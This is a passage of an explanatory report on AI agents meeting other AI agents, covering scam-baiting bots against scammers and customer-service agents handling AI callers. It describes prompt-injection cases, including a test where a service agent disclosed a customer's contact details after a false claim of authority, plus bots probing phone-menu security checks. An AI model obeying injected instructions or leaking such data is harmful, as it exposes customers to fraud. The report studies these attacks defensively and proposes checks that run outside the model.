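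|---|---|---|
| A bot conversation costs 32.33, as in the model | 62% | 49% |
| It costs one-eighth as much | 93% | 66% |

If conversations are cheap, baiting bots would have to make up nearly all of a scammer's targets to do any damage when accounts are free, but only two-thirds when accounts are expensive. The scammer's strategy would also change with these costs, so the only reliable conclusion is that a smaller share of bots is enough when accounts cost more.

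Even 58% is a very high share, since 29,000 of the 50,000 people Koorimannil targeted in a month would have had to be bots. Apate's 2.5 million conversations to date would have covered about 86 workers like him for one month. The share among targets who reply is easier to raise, because many real people ignore a stranger's message and a baiting bot always answers. A telephone company can also reach a high share on the calls it diverts. But no single operator could reach a high share across the whole trade, and Satyam and colleagues conclude that broad economic damage would take coordination among many organisations.

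### How many bots would find the most accounts

An operator who wants scammers' payment details needs fewer bots than one who wants to make scamming unprofitable. As bots become more common, scammers grow more suspicious and each bot collects less information.

| Bots among all targets | Bot conversations that yield payment details | Yield per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | About 20 |
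| 10% | 39% | 39 |
| 30% | 23% | About 69 |
| 45% | 18% | About 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 28 |

The yield peaks at about 45%. Past that point, adding more bots reduces the number of accounts that banks can freeze, although it still reduces the scammer's earnings. The yield falls because the simulated scammer knows how common bots are. A real scammer's estimate may depend more on rumours and news stories, so an operator has a reason to avoid publicity if it wants accounts and to seek publicity if it wants to discourage scammers.

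A bot's best strategy depends on how well the scammer can detect it. In the basic setting, a bot that asked for account details early got them in 22.9% of conversations, while one that waited for the scammer to bring them up got them in 9.9%. After the scammer's detection improved modestly, early questions became the clearest sign of a bot, and the rates were 9.7% and 9.4%.

Satyam and colleagues also simulated campaigns in which a scammer starts with 50 mule accounts and can't replace any that it loses. In one set of runs, they lowered the scammer's cost per turn, as automation would. At one-eighth of the original cost, the scammer stopped abandoning conversations and earned more from each, 40.1 points instead of 29.3. But it also gave away payment details more often and ran out of accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758, so its total earnings stayed at about 22,000 points. In this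 model, lower conversation costs make the scammer a better source of account numbers but don't raise its total earnings as long as accounts are hard to replace.

Contacting more people helped the scammer much more. When it spread the same number of bots over eight times as many targets, it got through 3,934 conversations before its accounts ran out, instead of 1,077, and earned nearly twice as much per conversation, so its total earnings were about seven times as high. Automation makes this easy, so a baiting programme that stays the same size while scammers send more messages will have less and less effect.

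### Does equal progress favour the baiting bot?

Satyam and colleagues claim that if scammers get better at detecting bots and bots get better at imitating victims at the same pace, the defender gains. They rate each ability from 0 to 1. But their table of "equal-pace" results pairs unequal numbers: detection of 0.10 with mimicry of 0.25, 0.25 with 0.50, and 0.50 with 0.75. Mimicry is higher each time, so it is not surprising that the share of conversations yielding an account rises from 22.9% to 36.7%. Results for equal numbers appear only in a chart.

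The paper's formulas allow a rough check of the equal pairs. Detection shifts victims' signals towards green and bots' signals towards red, while mimicry mixes the bot's signals with a victim's. The next table gives the geometric average of the factor by which a neutral reply from a bot changes the odds that the sender is a victim. The closer the factor is to 1, the harder the bot is to detect.

| Detection | Mimicry | Change in the odds per reply | Chosen as "equal pace" in the paper |
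|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | × 0.53 | Starting point |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | × 0.61 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | × 0.69 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | × 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | × 0.48 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | × 0.51 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | × 0.64 | No |

When mimicry and detection both progress by 0.25 or 0.50, the bot becomes slightly easier to detect than it was at the start. It becomes harder to detect only when both progress by 0.75. This calculation assumes that detection sharpens the signals before mimicry acts on them, which fits the published results and favours the bot. If detection acted last, the bot would become easier to detect at all three levels.

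Equal increases in mimicry and detection may not take equal effort either. The model doesn't show how much effort it takes to raise mimicry from 0.25 to 0.50, or whether a scammer could improve detection by the same amount with less effort.

The model also assumes that imitating a victim weakens every kind of detection. This holds for a scammer who judges by how believable the conversation is, but not for all detection software. In Hager and colleagues' tests, a human persona did not help models evade GPTZero. A scammer who runs every reply through such a detector might identify even a bot that plays a victim very convincingly.

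Most of the model's other numbers are assumptions too. Satyam and colleagues fitted two penalties, one for each turn and one for abandoning the conversation, to data from the email system of Siadati and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the game. The fit is loose. The simulated bots get an account in 22.9% of their conversations, compared with 31.7% in the email study, and that study's own counts don't consistently support its published rate. The scammers in the study were presumably mostly people, so the data doesn't describe conversations between two machines. One of the authors works at Cybera, which the paper lists among the organisations that use baiting agents.

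### Three hundred simulated phone calls

Basta and colleagues had language models play both sides of a phone scam. The scammer tried to get a card number, expiry date, security code and cardholder's name, while the baiting bot tried to keep the call going for up to 50 turns, giving out invented details if that helped. Each side had ten tactics, such as urgency, reassurance or technical jargon for the scammer, and delaying, asking questions or claiming technical trouble for the baiting bot. Before each turn, the models received the results of the 20 most recent games, so they could learn without retraining.

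The researchers ran 100 games with each of three older models.

| Model playing both sides | Average length in turns | Games the baiting bot won | Games in which the scammer got all the card details |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 42 | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 51% | 11% |
| Mixtral | 29 | 12% | 24% |

Because the same model always played both parts, the table can't show which model makes the best baiting bot. Mixtral may be a poor victim or a very good scammer. Testing which is true would require games between different models, such as DeepSeek's victim against GPT-4's scammer. A real operator will nearly always face a different model from its own.

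The results are also inconsistent. The scammer got all the card details in 24 of Mixtral's games, and hang-ups made up less than 0.1% of its 2,900 turns, so at most two games can have ended in a hang-up. At least 74 games should therefore have lasted the full 50 turns, but those alone would total 3,700 turns. It is unclear how many games ended and what counted as a win.

The researchers compared each model's choice of tactics with a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of tactics for each side such that neither would do better by changing only its own. The bots' choices were 29 to 80% closer to the equilibrium than random choices were, but the researchers calculated each equilibrium from the same games they were judging. For DeepSeek, asking a counter-question every time came almost as close as the bot's actual choices did, because counter-questions made up 72% of that equilibrium.

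Delaying was part of the best mixture of tactics for all three models. Counter-questions were part of it for two models and a small part for the third. The scammer gained most between turns 13 and 25, usually by reassuring the bot, which then handed over its invented card details too smoothly. Basta and colleagues estimate that a bot would need 1.5 to 6 seconds to produce each reply. That is much longer than the 300 milliseconds Apate aims for, and the delay could reveal the bot on a real call.

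Basta and colleagues reward the scammer for card details and, to a lesser extent, for other personal information such as an address, and they penalize it for the time it spends. A scammer "wins" by obtaining a card number that doesn't work, and the game has no mule accounts for it to lose. The game measures how well a bot can waste the scammer's time, which matters least when the scammer is software too. Dali Kaafar, one of the researchers, founded Apate.

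Neither game allows prompt injection. A baiting bot could send text that makes a scammer's language model reveal its payment details immediately, and a scammer could try the same trick to make the baiting bot admit that it is a bot. Two real bots may end up attacking each other's instructions, and neither game predicts which would win.

### What field evidence would settle

The first thing to measure is how many scammers are machines. Apate and the telephone companies already hold millions of conversations, so they could apply the tests for machine-generated text and speech to a random sample each month, after checking those tests against calls from scammers known to be people. Even an approximate trend would show whether they are still wasting human scammers' time.

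Operators could then compare the information their bots get from machines with what they get from people. If scammers' bots reveal mule accounts as readily as human workers do, automation helps the baiting side, as it does in Satyam and colleagues' campaigns. If a person takes over from the software before any account number appears, baiting bots will have to fool that person and may collect far fewer account numbers. The records should therefore show when the account number appeared and whether the style or speed of the replies changed just before it.

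The price of a mule account matters at least as much. Banks can see how long a reported account had been receiving money and how soon the same scammers began using another. If scammers replace accounts within a day at little cost, freezing them is only a nuisance. A rising price on criminal markets would suggest a shortage.

Finding the threshold requires an experiment. A telephone company could randomly divide its customers' numbers into groups, send 10%, 30% or 60% of each group's suspicious calls to bots, and block the rest. The model predicts that scammers will hang up sooner in the groups with more bots, and that the number of accounts found per 1,000 calls will stop increasing at some share between 10% and 60%. But if scammers can't tell the groups apart, they will react only to the average share, and the company would have to vary the share over time or between countries instead.

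The cheapest test would pair different current models against one another, without real scammers. Researchers could give the model playing the scammer a limited number of accounts that cost money to replace, and let both sides use detectors and planted instructions. This would show whether the baiting bot keeps its advantage when its opponent has the same tools, though it wouldn't show how criminals behave.

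## Customer-service agents and automated callers

When a customer's AI assistant calls a company's automated service line, the customer and the company may want the same outcome. For example, the assistant may request a refund for a faulty kettle, and the shop wants to pay the refunds it owes. But an attacker's bot can call the same line and make the same request in the same words. The company has to serve the assistant and refuse the attacker, often with no person on the call.

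### Assistants that phone businesses

Google opened Call for Me, Gemini's calling feature, to testers on 24 September 2026. In *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, Oberoi (2026) reports that a user can hand over an errand as small as adding a pizza to an order. Gemini starts by explaining that it is calling on someone's behalf. According to TechSpot, the user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point, which Google's version from the year before did not allow.

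At launch, Gemini could not make a payment or share health information during a call, so the user had to step in for either, according to Chen (2026) in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*. That restriction can also help the business, because a voice that introduces itself as Gemini and then reads out a card number is probably not Gemini.

Businesses hung up on Meta's assistant, Muse. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report on Meta's internal posts, shows why Meta briefly tried using human contractors to make the calls. In some tests, human callers succeeded 95 to 98% of the time, which a Meta vice president contrasted with the "lower percentage of AI calling". Meta withdrew the contractors but continued the AI calls, which were available to paying subscribers by 12 November, according to *Meta's Muse can now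 make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026).

AI Rudder launched CALL-E the next day. It works inside other companies' assistants, including ChatGPT and Muse, and dials only after the user has approved the exact plan for that call. A business may therefore receive a call from one company's voice agent, acting for another company's assistant on behalf of a customer of both.

Some lawful machine callers do a job for an organisation or speak for a person who is on the line. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) mentions that clinics may use AI agents to check a patient's insurance, and that insured people may use AI to translate for them during a call. Pindrop sells fraud detection to call centres, so it has no commercial reason to play down the danger of machine callers.

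If a company has no rules for calls from AI agents, the employee who answers has to decide how to handle them. *Who's Really Calling?* (Scott, 2026), a post sponsored by the contact-centre firm TTEC Digital, describes a large American bank's first call from a customer's AI agent, which was trying to negotiate a debt. The employee had no policy to follow, authenticated the AI and agreed a settlement. This is a vendor's anecdote about an unnamed bank, but it is plausible. If the employee asked the usual security questions, the agent must have had the customer's answers, and any other program with those answers could have made the same deal.

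### Attackers on the same lines

In the best-documented attack on an AI service agent in 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted support tool. The tool could email password-reset links to people locked out of their accounts, and the attackers had it send the links to their own addresses. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the takeovers to a bug that stopped the system from checking whether the address belonged to the account.

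According to the Maine Attorney General's listing (2026), the breach began on 17 April and affected 20,225 people. Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. The total is an upper limit because some of the people who reset a password through the tool were probably the real owners (SecurityWeek, *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*). The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions for the attack were spreading on Telegram the day Meta found the vulnerability, and the hackers said the attack failed against every account with a second login step.

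In this incident, a stranger could choose where the reset link went, and there are two explanations for why. A threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security compared chatbots with human support staff, whom callers can also trick into granting access. Meta says the tool worked as intended and the fault was in separate code. If Meta is right, a chatbot that was harder to persuade would have made no difference, because nobody had to persuade it.

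Vendors say other attacks are more common, but these attacks are much harder to verify. Pindrop reports that fraud using AI rose 1,210% among its customers in 2025, while other fraud rose 195%. Without the starting amounts, it is hard to tell from these percentages how much fraud now uses AI. If AI accounted for 1% of fraud cases at the start of the year, its share would have reached about 4% by the end. If it started at 10%, its share would have reached 33%.

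At one American healthcare provider, Pindrop counted over 15,000 fraudulent bot calls from the summer of 2025 onwards. The bots first explored the phone menu to learn which choices led to a security check, then tested stolen birth dates and social security numbers there without ever reaching an employee. Pindrop's researchers found no traces of synthetic speech in these calls and recognised the bots by their command-like inputs, so a detector that listens for artificial voices would have missed them.

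Shops face bots that ask for small refunds. Pindrop's example is a $21 return, too little to attract attention by itself. Two thousand such returns would cost a shop $42,000.

The research firm Gartner found that within a year, AI deepfake attacks had hit 41% of the chief information security officers it surveyed (Kobie, 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*). That figure counts a company with one fake call the same as a company with thousands, so an operator can't use it to estimate what share of its own callers are hostile.

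### Ten thousand calls

Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls, 9,000 from people and 1,000 from machines. Of the machine calls, 800 come from customers' assistants and 200 are hostile. The company's detector catches 90% of machines and wrongly flags 5% of people, and the company hangs up on every flagged call.

The system stops 180 attacks but also turns away 720 customers' assistants and 450 people, so only 13% of the callers it cuts off are hostile bots.

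A better detector would hardly help. Even a perfect one would block all 800 assistants along with the 200 hostile bots, which is still four honest callers for each attack. The problem is the rule, which blocks callers for being machines when most of the machines are calling for customers.

The rule also does almost nothing about human fraudsters. If 100 of the 9,000 people are fraudsters, the detector flags about five of them, by accident.

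Now suppose the company ignores who is calling and instead checks the requests that could cost it money. All 300 attackers make such a request, and so do 1,200 honest callers. The company sends each request to the app or phone number it already has on file for the customer and acts only if the customer approves. Assume this stops 95% of attacks. Assume also that 3% of honest customers can't respond, for example because they have lost their phone, and have to talk to an employee.

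| Callers | Hang up on flagged calls | Confirm costly requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile bots stopped, of 200 | 180 | 190 |
| Human fraudsters stopped, of 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Honest callers turned away | 1,165 | 0 |
| Honest callers sent to an employee | 0 | 36 |

The 95% and 3% are assumptions, and a company would have to measure its own rates. If attackers often control the customer's phone as well, confirmation would stop fewer of them. But the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Even if confirmation stopped only two-thirds of attackers, that would be 200 of the 300, compared with 185 for the detector, and it would turn nobody away.

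A flag from the detector can still prompt the company to look more closely at a costly request, or help it count how many machines call.

### What to check, and when

A procedure that follows from this example treats people and machines alike:

1. Find out which account the request concerns, and whether the caller is its holder.
2. If an assistant is calling for the holder, check that the holder gave it authority for this request.
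3. Limit what any conversation can set in motion, whoever is calling.
4. Confirm risky actions through a channel the customer set up earlier.
5. Cap the length and cost of each conversation.
6. Pass the caller to a person when the bot reaches a cap or a request falls outside the rules.
7. Keep a record of what the caller asked for, which checks it passed and what the company's systems then did.

Security questions are a weak way to carry out the first step, because criminals can buy the answers or get clues to them from bots. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested eleven voice agents on simulated service calls, with 33 calls for each scenario. The agents withstood all 33 calls in which the caller tried to get past the checks with a story about a branch manager, and they did nearly as well against a caller posing as a bank employee. But they properly handled only 11 of the 33 calls in which the caller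 kept failing verification, 13 in which the caller tried to learn which detail was wrong, and 11 in which the caller tried to get a name or an address.

An agent that tells a caller which detail is wrong makes guessing far easier. Suppose a caller has to give the customer's day and month of birth, which has 366 possible values, and the last four digits of a card, which have 10,000. Telling the caller which of the two is wrong cuts the maximum number of guesses from 3.66 million to 10,366. The agent should give the same reply to every failed attempt, and a separate program should count failures across all calls about that account.

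On the web, the second step can use a delegated permission like the one Ana gave her assistant. Phone calls have no common standard for this, but a company can send the account holder a message such as "An assistant is asking to return your kettle. Allow?" Until the holder answers, the assistant gets the same service as any unidentified caller, which is enough for many errands.

| Request | What the company needs first |
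|---|---|
| Opening hours, or whether the kettle is in stock | Nothing |
| A booking | A number or address that can confirm it |
| The status of an order | The order number and a contact that matches it |
| A refund to the original card | The account holder, or an assistant with permission |
| A refund to a different account | The holder's approval through the old contact, then an employee's |
| A new email address or phone number | The holder's approval through the old contact, and a delay |

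The last row describes the step that failed at Instagram. An attacker who can change the contact details on file controls every later confirmation, so the company has to check requests to change them more strictly than most payments. Customers who have really lost access to their old phone and email will need help from an employee, which will be slow.

A refund limit on each conversation doesn't stop the bots that claim $21 refunds, since each claim falls below it. The company has to add up refunds by account, card and delivery address, and over the whole day.

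Employees need limits as well, because a fraudster who can't get past the bot will ask for a person. An employee should also be unable to send a refund to a new account without the account holder's approval. If a check fails anyway, records let the company repair the damage. Meta cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty path had produced, which it could do only because it knew which links those were.

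### Prompt injection

A service agent's language model receives its operator's instructions, the caller's words and any documents it looks up as one long text. Training teaches the model to give the operator's instructions more weight, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in the text the model reads. These can arrive in a spoken sentence, a chat message, an order note or the name on an account, and an honest assistant can pass them on unknowingly.

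Some injections are lies about who is calling. In a test on the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a controlled environment for attacking AI agents, a telecoms service agent running on GPT-5.2 received a message that falsely claimed internal authority. The agent looked up the customer and disclosed their email address, phone number and postal address.

Agents often resist such attempts. On *VAmoS Bench*, they passed the spoken prompt-injection scenario on 32 of 33 calls, and the remaining call went ungraded. So the test recorded no failures at all. Still, 32 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%, and an attacker can call more than once. If an injection works with probability p on each call, the chance that at least one of n calls succeeds is

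1 − (1 − p)^n

If an injected instruction has a 1% chance of working on each call, an attacker who makes 300 calls has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can place 300 calls in an afternoon and change the wording each time. Filtering messages for injected instructions is worth doing because it lowers the chance of success per call, but an attacker can make up for that by calling more often.

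Limits on actions don't depend on the model's judgement. Suppose the shop's bot can't pay refunds itself and can only send requests to an ordinary program, such as one to refund $40 on order 1182. The program checks that the order belongs to the account holder who passed verification, that it cost at least $40, that the money will go back to the original card and that the day's total refunds are within a set limit. An attacker who completely controls the model can still only send such requests, so the worst outcome is a refund to the customer's own card.

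The same reasoning applies to what the model can read. The telecoms agent in the *DTap* test could look up a customer by number without proof that the caller was that customer. If a program had opened a customer's record only after that customer passed a check, the agent would have had nothing to disclose, however convincing the message. Many companies give their bots access to the whole database because it's simpler to set up.

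Such limits fail if the code behind them is wrong, as Instagram's was. Engineers can test that code without the model by sending it requests it should refuse, such as one to send a reset link to an unfamiliar address. They can run thousands of these tests in minutes and get the same result every time, which is impossible with a chatbot.

A customer's assistant needs the same protection from the shop. A dishonest seller's bot could try to inject instructions that make the assistant reveal its user's address or accept a higher price. Gemini could not pay during a call, which limited what such a seller could gain.

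### Loops and stopping rules

Conversations between two honest bots can also fail without an attacker. If a shop's bot ends each message by asking whether it can help with anything else, and a customer's assistant always replies with polite thanks, both are following their instructions but the conversation never ends. The circular conversation between PARRY and DOCTOR in 1972 cost almost nothing, but language models usually cost money for each word they process.

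The cost grows faster than the conversation, because a model rereads everything said so far before each reply. If every message has t tokens, a conversation of n messages makes the two models together read about

t × n² / 2

tokens. With 100 tokens per message, about 75 words, a conversation of 40 messages adds up to 78,000 tokens. One of 1,000 messages adds up to 50 million. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the short conversation costs 8 cents and the long one $50, so 25 times as many messages cost 640 times as much. Vendors often charge less for text that a model has read before, which lowers both figures without changing the pattern.

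An attacker can call a company just to use up its computing, staff or supplies. *Aegis* (2026), a framework for testing the security of voice agents, lists this resource abuse as one of five kinds of attack. The other four are getting past identity checks, extracting private data, gaining powers the caller shouldn't have and feeding the system false information.

A single limit on the number of turns would stop every loop, but a low one would cut off people with complicated problems. A combination works better:

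- The operator sets the maximum length from its own records, well above nearly all conversations that ended successfully.
- A program notes the facts that matter, such as the order number, date and price, and ends the conversation when several turns pass without any change in them.
- The bot doesn't reply to a message that contains only thanks or a goodbye.
- The operator limits how often one account or number can start a new conversation, because a bot that gets cut off may simply call again.
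- A spending limit for the whole service raises an alarm before the bill does.

The program that enforces these rules should run outside the model, for the same reason as the refund checks. A bot that reaches a limit should say that it is ending the conversation and offer an employee or a written form. Otherwise a customer's assistant may report to its user that the shop hung up, or try again with the same result.

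### False agreement

Two machines can also finish a call quickly without having agreed to the same thing. In the Spanish freight calls, agents sometimes took a murmured "ok" as consent to a price. In AI Rudder's example, a restaurant host says "Tuesday at..." and pauses to check, and the assistant answers "Great, Tuesday it is". The assistant can then report a booking that the restaurant never made.

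A plain "yes" can't catch a misheard detail, because each side is agreeing to what it thinks it heard. It works better for the shop's bot to state the date, price and quantity separately and for the other side to repeat each value. If the shop says fifteen kettles and the assistant repeats fifty, both programs can detect the error. The shop should then send a written confirmation, and treat the deal as closed only after the assistant or its user accepts it. CALL-E gives its user the exact lines from the call that support its report, which helps the user check the result, but the restaurant gets no record from this and needs its own.

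### Who gets the better deal

Two machines that bargain with each other reach agreement easily, but they have more trouble reaching a good one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts in which some information was private, and compared the results with a theoretical benchmark of two perfectly rational bargainers who reason by Bayes' rule.

| | Language models | Rational benchmark |
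|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible value achieved, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share left after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models found nearly all the value that a deal could create, then lost about 30% of it by taking too long. If the first round carries no penalty, the averages imply that each further round reduced the remaining value by roughly 15%. That rate was set by the experiment's design, and losses from delay vary in practice. A shop selling kettles loses almost nothing from an extra round between two programs, but a haulier with an empty lorry may lose a day's work.

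The more capable models created more value and were less likely to sign a contract that left their own side worse off than no deal. Their advantage was much weaker once delay counted against them, so a more capable model doesn't seem to fix slowness.

That experiment concerns the total value, while *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines who gets it. The researchers had various models act as buyers and sellers of consumer goods and found large differences in the deals the models won for their users. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. The researchers call such bargaining an inherently imbalanced game and advise users to be careful about handing these decisions to an agent. Newer models probably make fewer outright blunders, but the imbalance is less likely to disappear because it depends on the difference between the two models, and a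 large retailer can usually afford a better one than a customer on a free plan.

A market with many sellers might protect customers, because their assistants can compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, tested this with consumer assistants and business service agents that searched, asked questions, negotiated and paid. The best models came close to the ideal outcome only when their search results were ideal, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model tended to take the first proposal it received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying quickly as from making a better offer.

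That bias hurts customers and careful businesses because it rewards whoever answers first. An operator can correct it without a better model by having a program collect offers for a fixed period, then show them to the assistant all at once in random order. A program can also store the customer's maximum price and reject any deal above it, which prevents the worst contracts. The maximum shouldn't appear in the model's instructions, because the agents on *VAmoS Bench* were poor at keeping details from a caller who tried to extract them. These measures don't make a weaker model better at bargaining, so a customer whose assistant is outmatched does better with a fixed price.

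### When a form should replace the conversation

Two programs that talk in sentences are using a method designed for people, and they could often exchange a structured request instead. For example, a customer's assistant sends the product number, quantity, maximum price and requested delivery date. The shop's system returns a price, a delivery date and an expiry time for the offer, which the assistant accepts or declines.

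A structured request removes the mishearing and most of the loops that occur when two machines talk. It also reduces the risk of prompt injection, since a field that holds only a number can't hold an instruction, though a comments field can. A signature can cover the whole request, so both sides can later prove what it contained. If the price is fixed, the exchange takes only one round.

A shop should prefer a structured data exchange to conversation when both sides are software and the same few details settle nearly every case, as with stock questions, bookings, order tracking and ordinary returns. Conversation remains better for complaints, unusual requests and customers who don't yet know what to ask for. A shop that gets ten calls a day has little reason to build such a system, though a booking service may provide one.

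If the shop's bot recognises during a call that the caller is an assistant, it can offer the address of a web form where assistants can place requests. The assistant has to check that the address belongs to the shop, because an impostor's bot could offer a fake one. The shop also has to keep the telephone line open for people and for assistants that can't use the form, without giving them worse prices or longer waits.

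### Who is bound by the agreement

A company is generally responsible for what its own bot promises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The airline would probably have been just as responsible if an AI assistant had asked the question for the customer.

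American law is unusually clear about contracts made by software acting for both sides. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The act was written in 1999 for ordering systems that followed fixed rules. How well it fits a spoken call between two language models is less certain.

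The act also lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly. This gives shops a legal reason to have their bots read orders back. The rule may not help a customer whose automated assistant made the mistake, because it covers only mistakes made by the person.

The harder question is whether an assistant had authority to agree. Under ordinary agency law, a person's authority to act for someone else has to come from something that other person said or did, so claiming to have it isn't enough. Courts may not treat software the same way, but a shop would be unwise to rely on an assistant's statement that it may spend $500. A permission the user approved, or a confirmation from the user's phone, is much better evidence.

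Most users will probably be bound by what they approved. If Ana's assistant orders fifteen kettles when she approved one, she has a good argument against paying for the other fourteen, provided she can show what she approved. A record that includes the approved plan, like the one AI Rudder keeps, would help her. Her chance of recovering a loss from the company that runs the assistant depends mostly on the company's terms of service, which usually limit what it owes.
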